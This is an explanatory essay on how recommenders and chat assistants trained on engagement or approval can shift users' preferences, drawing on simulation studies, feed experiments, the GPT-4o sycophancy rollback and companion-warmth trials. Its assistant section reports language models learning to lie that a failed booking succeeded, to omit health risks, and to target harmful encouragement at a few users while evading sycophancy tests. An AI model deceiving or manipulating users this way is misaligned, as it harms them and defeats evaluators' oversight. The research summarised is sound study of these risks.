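*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that, before launching a new recommender, platforms forecast how it would change users' tastes. The method trains a model on past records of what people were offered and what they chose, then uses it to simulate the same people using the new recommender.

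A platform also needs a way to judge the forecast. The researchers compare the predicted tastes with two baselines, the tastes people started with and those they would have developed under random recommendations. They call the changes that occur under random recommendations natural shifts. The table shows the total value of what simulated users chose, measured against three sets of tastes.

| What the recommender maximised | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
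|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement plus value by both baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-run engagement got 31 per cent more of it than the short-sighted one, by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' initial tastes, the content they chose had slightly negative value. Adding the two baselines to the goal fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. The researchers call the loss slight, which is a fairer description of the loss relative to the short-sighted system, about 8 per cent.

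These users were also simulated, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the system. When they estimated the effects from past records, they ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the worst one's total score, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36. Calling the effects of a random feed natural is also odd, since hardly anyone chooses to use one. Carroll and colleagues present it as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

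### Whose tastes should count

Even a perfect forecast of a change in preferences wouldn't show whether the change is bad. In the outrage example, that depends on when the viewer's tastes are measured. The table treats minutes as if they measured value to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Tastes used to judge the month | 30 days of documentaries | 30 days of outrage clips |
|---|---|---|
| On day 1 | 300 | 240 |
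| On each day as it happens | 300 | 522 |
| On day 30 | 300 | 600 |

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible standards, including these three, and finds serious problems with all of them. Recommenders trained on long-run engagement in effect use the standard in the middle row, because each click reflects the user's tastes at the time. The paper proves, for a simple class of cases, that a system with a long enough horizon will influence people if they give more reward on average after being influenced. Judging by final tastes is worse, because it ignores what the person wanted before the system influenced them. Standard methods for training chatbots come close to this, since people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

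Serving people's initial tastes can trap them, even though it seems safer. If someone already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first measures their tastes, it will keep feeding that interest, and may even restore it if it fades. Serving initial tastes can also lead people into a life they hate. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he disliked it.

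We can't tell good influence from bad using these numbers. If we replaced the outrage clips with lectures on Roman concrete, which a beginner watches for 8 minutes and an enthusiast for 20, the two tables would stay the same, but most people would call the change in the viewer an education. The objection to outrage must therefore rest on something other than watch time, such as whether the clips mislead people, or whether the viewer would have agreed to the change in advance.

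Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that allows influence only if the result is at least as good as leaving the person alone, judged by every set of tastes they might end up with. Suppose our viewer would keep watching documentaries if left alone. The rule blocks the outrage clips because, by the viewer's day 1 tastes, they are worth 240 and the documentaries are worth 300. It also blocks the lectures, which are worth less than the documentaries by those same tastes.

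Shortening the horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A system optimized only for today's clicks will show clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Facebook's long test of its clickbait penalties showed that platforms have good reason to look further ahead. But a horizon long enough to include that loss of trust may also be long enough for the system to benefit from changing people's tastes.

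### What happens on real feeds

The simulations don't show whether any of this happens to real people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and there is still little direct evidence. Part of the difficulty, according to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), is that experiments with real users have to fit within platforms' policies and usually cover short periods. Simulations can run for as long as researchers like, but their results depend on the assumptions built into them.

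The social-good campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* is good evidence that a recommender can turn a temporary change in behaviour into a lasting one. But the change may have lasted because people's feeds were different, even if their preferences stayed the same. The researchers even suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to discover interests people already have.

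The seven-week experiment on X in 2023 comes closer to showing a change in the users themselves. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and made some of their political opinions more conservative. It also led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was switched off. But the opposite switch had no comparable effect, and neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with. In the 2020 test on Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds had no significant effect on polarisation or other key political attitudes.

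Political opinions differ from tastes in content, since someone can change their mind about a war without wanting to watch more clips about it. Following an account is closer to a taste because people choose to follow and can unfollow, though many never remove accounts they have lost interest in. A few months may also be too short to reverse the effects of years of using a feed. Current evidence clearly shows that feeds change what people see and do, and can sometimes change what they think, but nobody has shown that feeds have an effect as large as the shift from 8 minutes to 20.

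### Assistants that learn from approval

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT can also learn from their users, usually from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. As with feeds, the developer rewards the system for user reactions that the system can influence. Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing clips, an assistant writes each reply for one person. It can agree a little more warmly or leave out an unwelcome fact, and usually nobody else reads the same reply, so there is no other reaction to compare.

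Users tell an assistant what they want, which is better evidence of their purpose than a click on a home page. Time spent is harder to interpret, because a two-hour conversation could mean that the user enjoys the assistant's company or that the assistant has repeatedly failed to fix a spreadsheet.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. The simulated users' preferences did not change. They still wanted a ticket, and approved of the reply because they couldn't tell that the booking had failed.

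In another setting, which is more like the outrage example, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic, but they argue that an assistant could learn to pick out the few people who would react this way.

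They tested that idea with simulated therapy conversations in which only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else sensible advice. The harmful encouragement would not show up in average results, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect it. Adding safety data to the training helped little, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about the ticket but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

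### The flattering GPT-4o update

A milder form of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

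Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good results in user trials persuaded OpenAI to launch it.

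This case was relatively easy to catch because the change was sudden and people complained. If an assistant became slightly more flattering each month and users came to expect it, they might not complain, and the ratings might keep rising.

OpenAI has since said that it cares less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people leave having done what they came for. In its published constitution for its assistant, Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. These are sensible aims, and the first suits the viewer with the dripping tap well. But the GPT-4o update went wrong because of approval ratings, and a promise not to maximise time spent doesn't prevent that kind of failure.

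### What people give a thumbs-up

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked at which conversations with Claude people approve of. The researchers used AI models to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example because Claude confirmed that a partner is a narcissist or wrote every message in a family dispute. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

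In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice, or adopted its moral judgement, against their own values. Approval seems to fall when people notice the harm. Users who had gone against their values had often expressed regret in the conversation, whereas people who adopt a false belief usually don't know that it's false.

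The study doesn't show that distortion caused the higher ratings, because people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The study also tested a standard preference model, a tool that developers often use to train assistants and that scores replies according to several kinds of human judgement. The researchers had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts and picked those the model scored highest. This didn't change the rate of harmful replies much, so the preference model was less biased than raw thumbs-up ratings, though it did little to discourage such replies.

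### How much flattery people want

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant without knowing which was which. When asked, 54.6 per cent said they would like to keep talking to the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention its objective advice.

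The researchers also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with the flattering assistant became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. Their satisfaction with their real social lives averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. The effect on satisfaction was small, but a record of how they spent their time would not have shown it.

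*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its participants rated a chatbot with extra flattery as no more useful or enjoyable than the ordinary version, and if anything liked it slightly less. But this study compared extra flattery with the usual amount, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality and disagreement. People may like flattery only up to a point. If so, an assistant trained on approval would settle at a moderate level of flattery instead of becoming steadily more flattering. The researchers think companies may already have reached the level users prefer.

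### Four weeks with a warmer assistant

That level could still change what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

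In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warmer versions had lost some of their appeal and people had grown to like the colder ones. A developer who asked for ratings after one conversation would overestimate how much people like warmth in the long run.

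Even so, people who had talked to the warmer versions were about 6 points more likely to say they would seek companionship from AI in future. In a separate group who had only one conversation, warmth made no significant difference a month later. This is some of the best evidence that a system can change what people want from it, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and asked people what they would do in future. But they asked at the end of the month, so the effect might have faded afterwards, and people who say they will seek out an AI companion may not do so.

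As the weeks went on, participants also reported more sadness when their conversations ended, especially with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues treat this sadness as a sign of wanting, although it differs from the unconscious pull that Berridge describes. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. For 23 per cent of participants, sadness grew while liking fell. For 45 per cent, both increased, which looks more like an ordinary friendship or hobby. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would lead to one more person whose sadness grew while their liking fell.

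The warmer versions made no difference to people's emotional or social health after four weeks. Letting the assistant remember earlier conversations also had little effect on most outcomes. Attachment and demand for companionship were highest with a moderately warm version, and the warmest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version people became most attached to, and new models had been getting warmer each year.

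Evidence on people who choose companion apps for themselves is weaker. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a blog post, describes an August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which users who confided most in an AI companion had the lowest well-being, particularly if they had few people to talk to. The post attributes the low well-being to confiding, but a comparison between users can't rule out that unhappy people confide more. Dolan's *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the evidence does not show true attachment or a distinct addiction.
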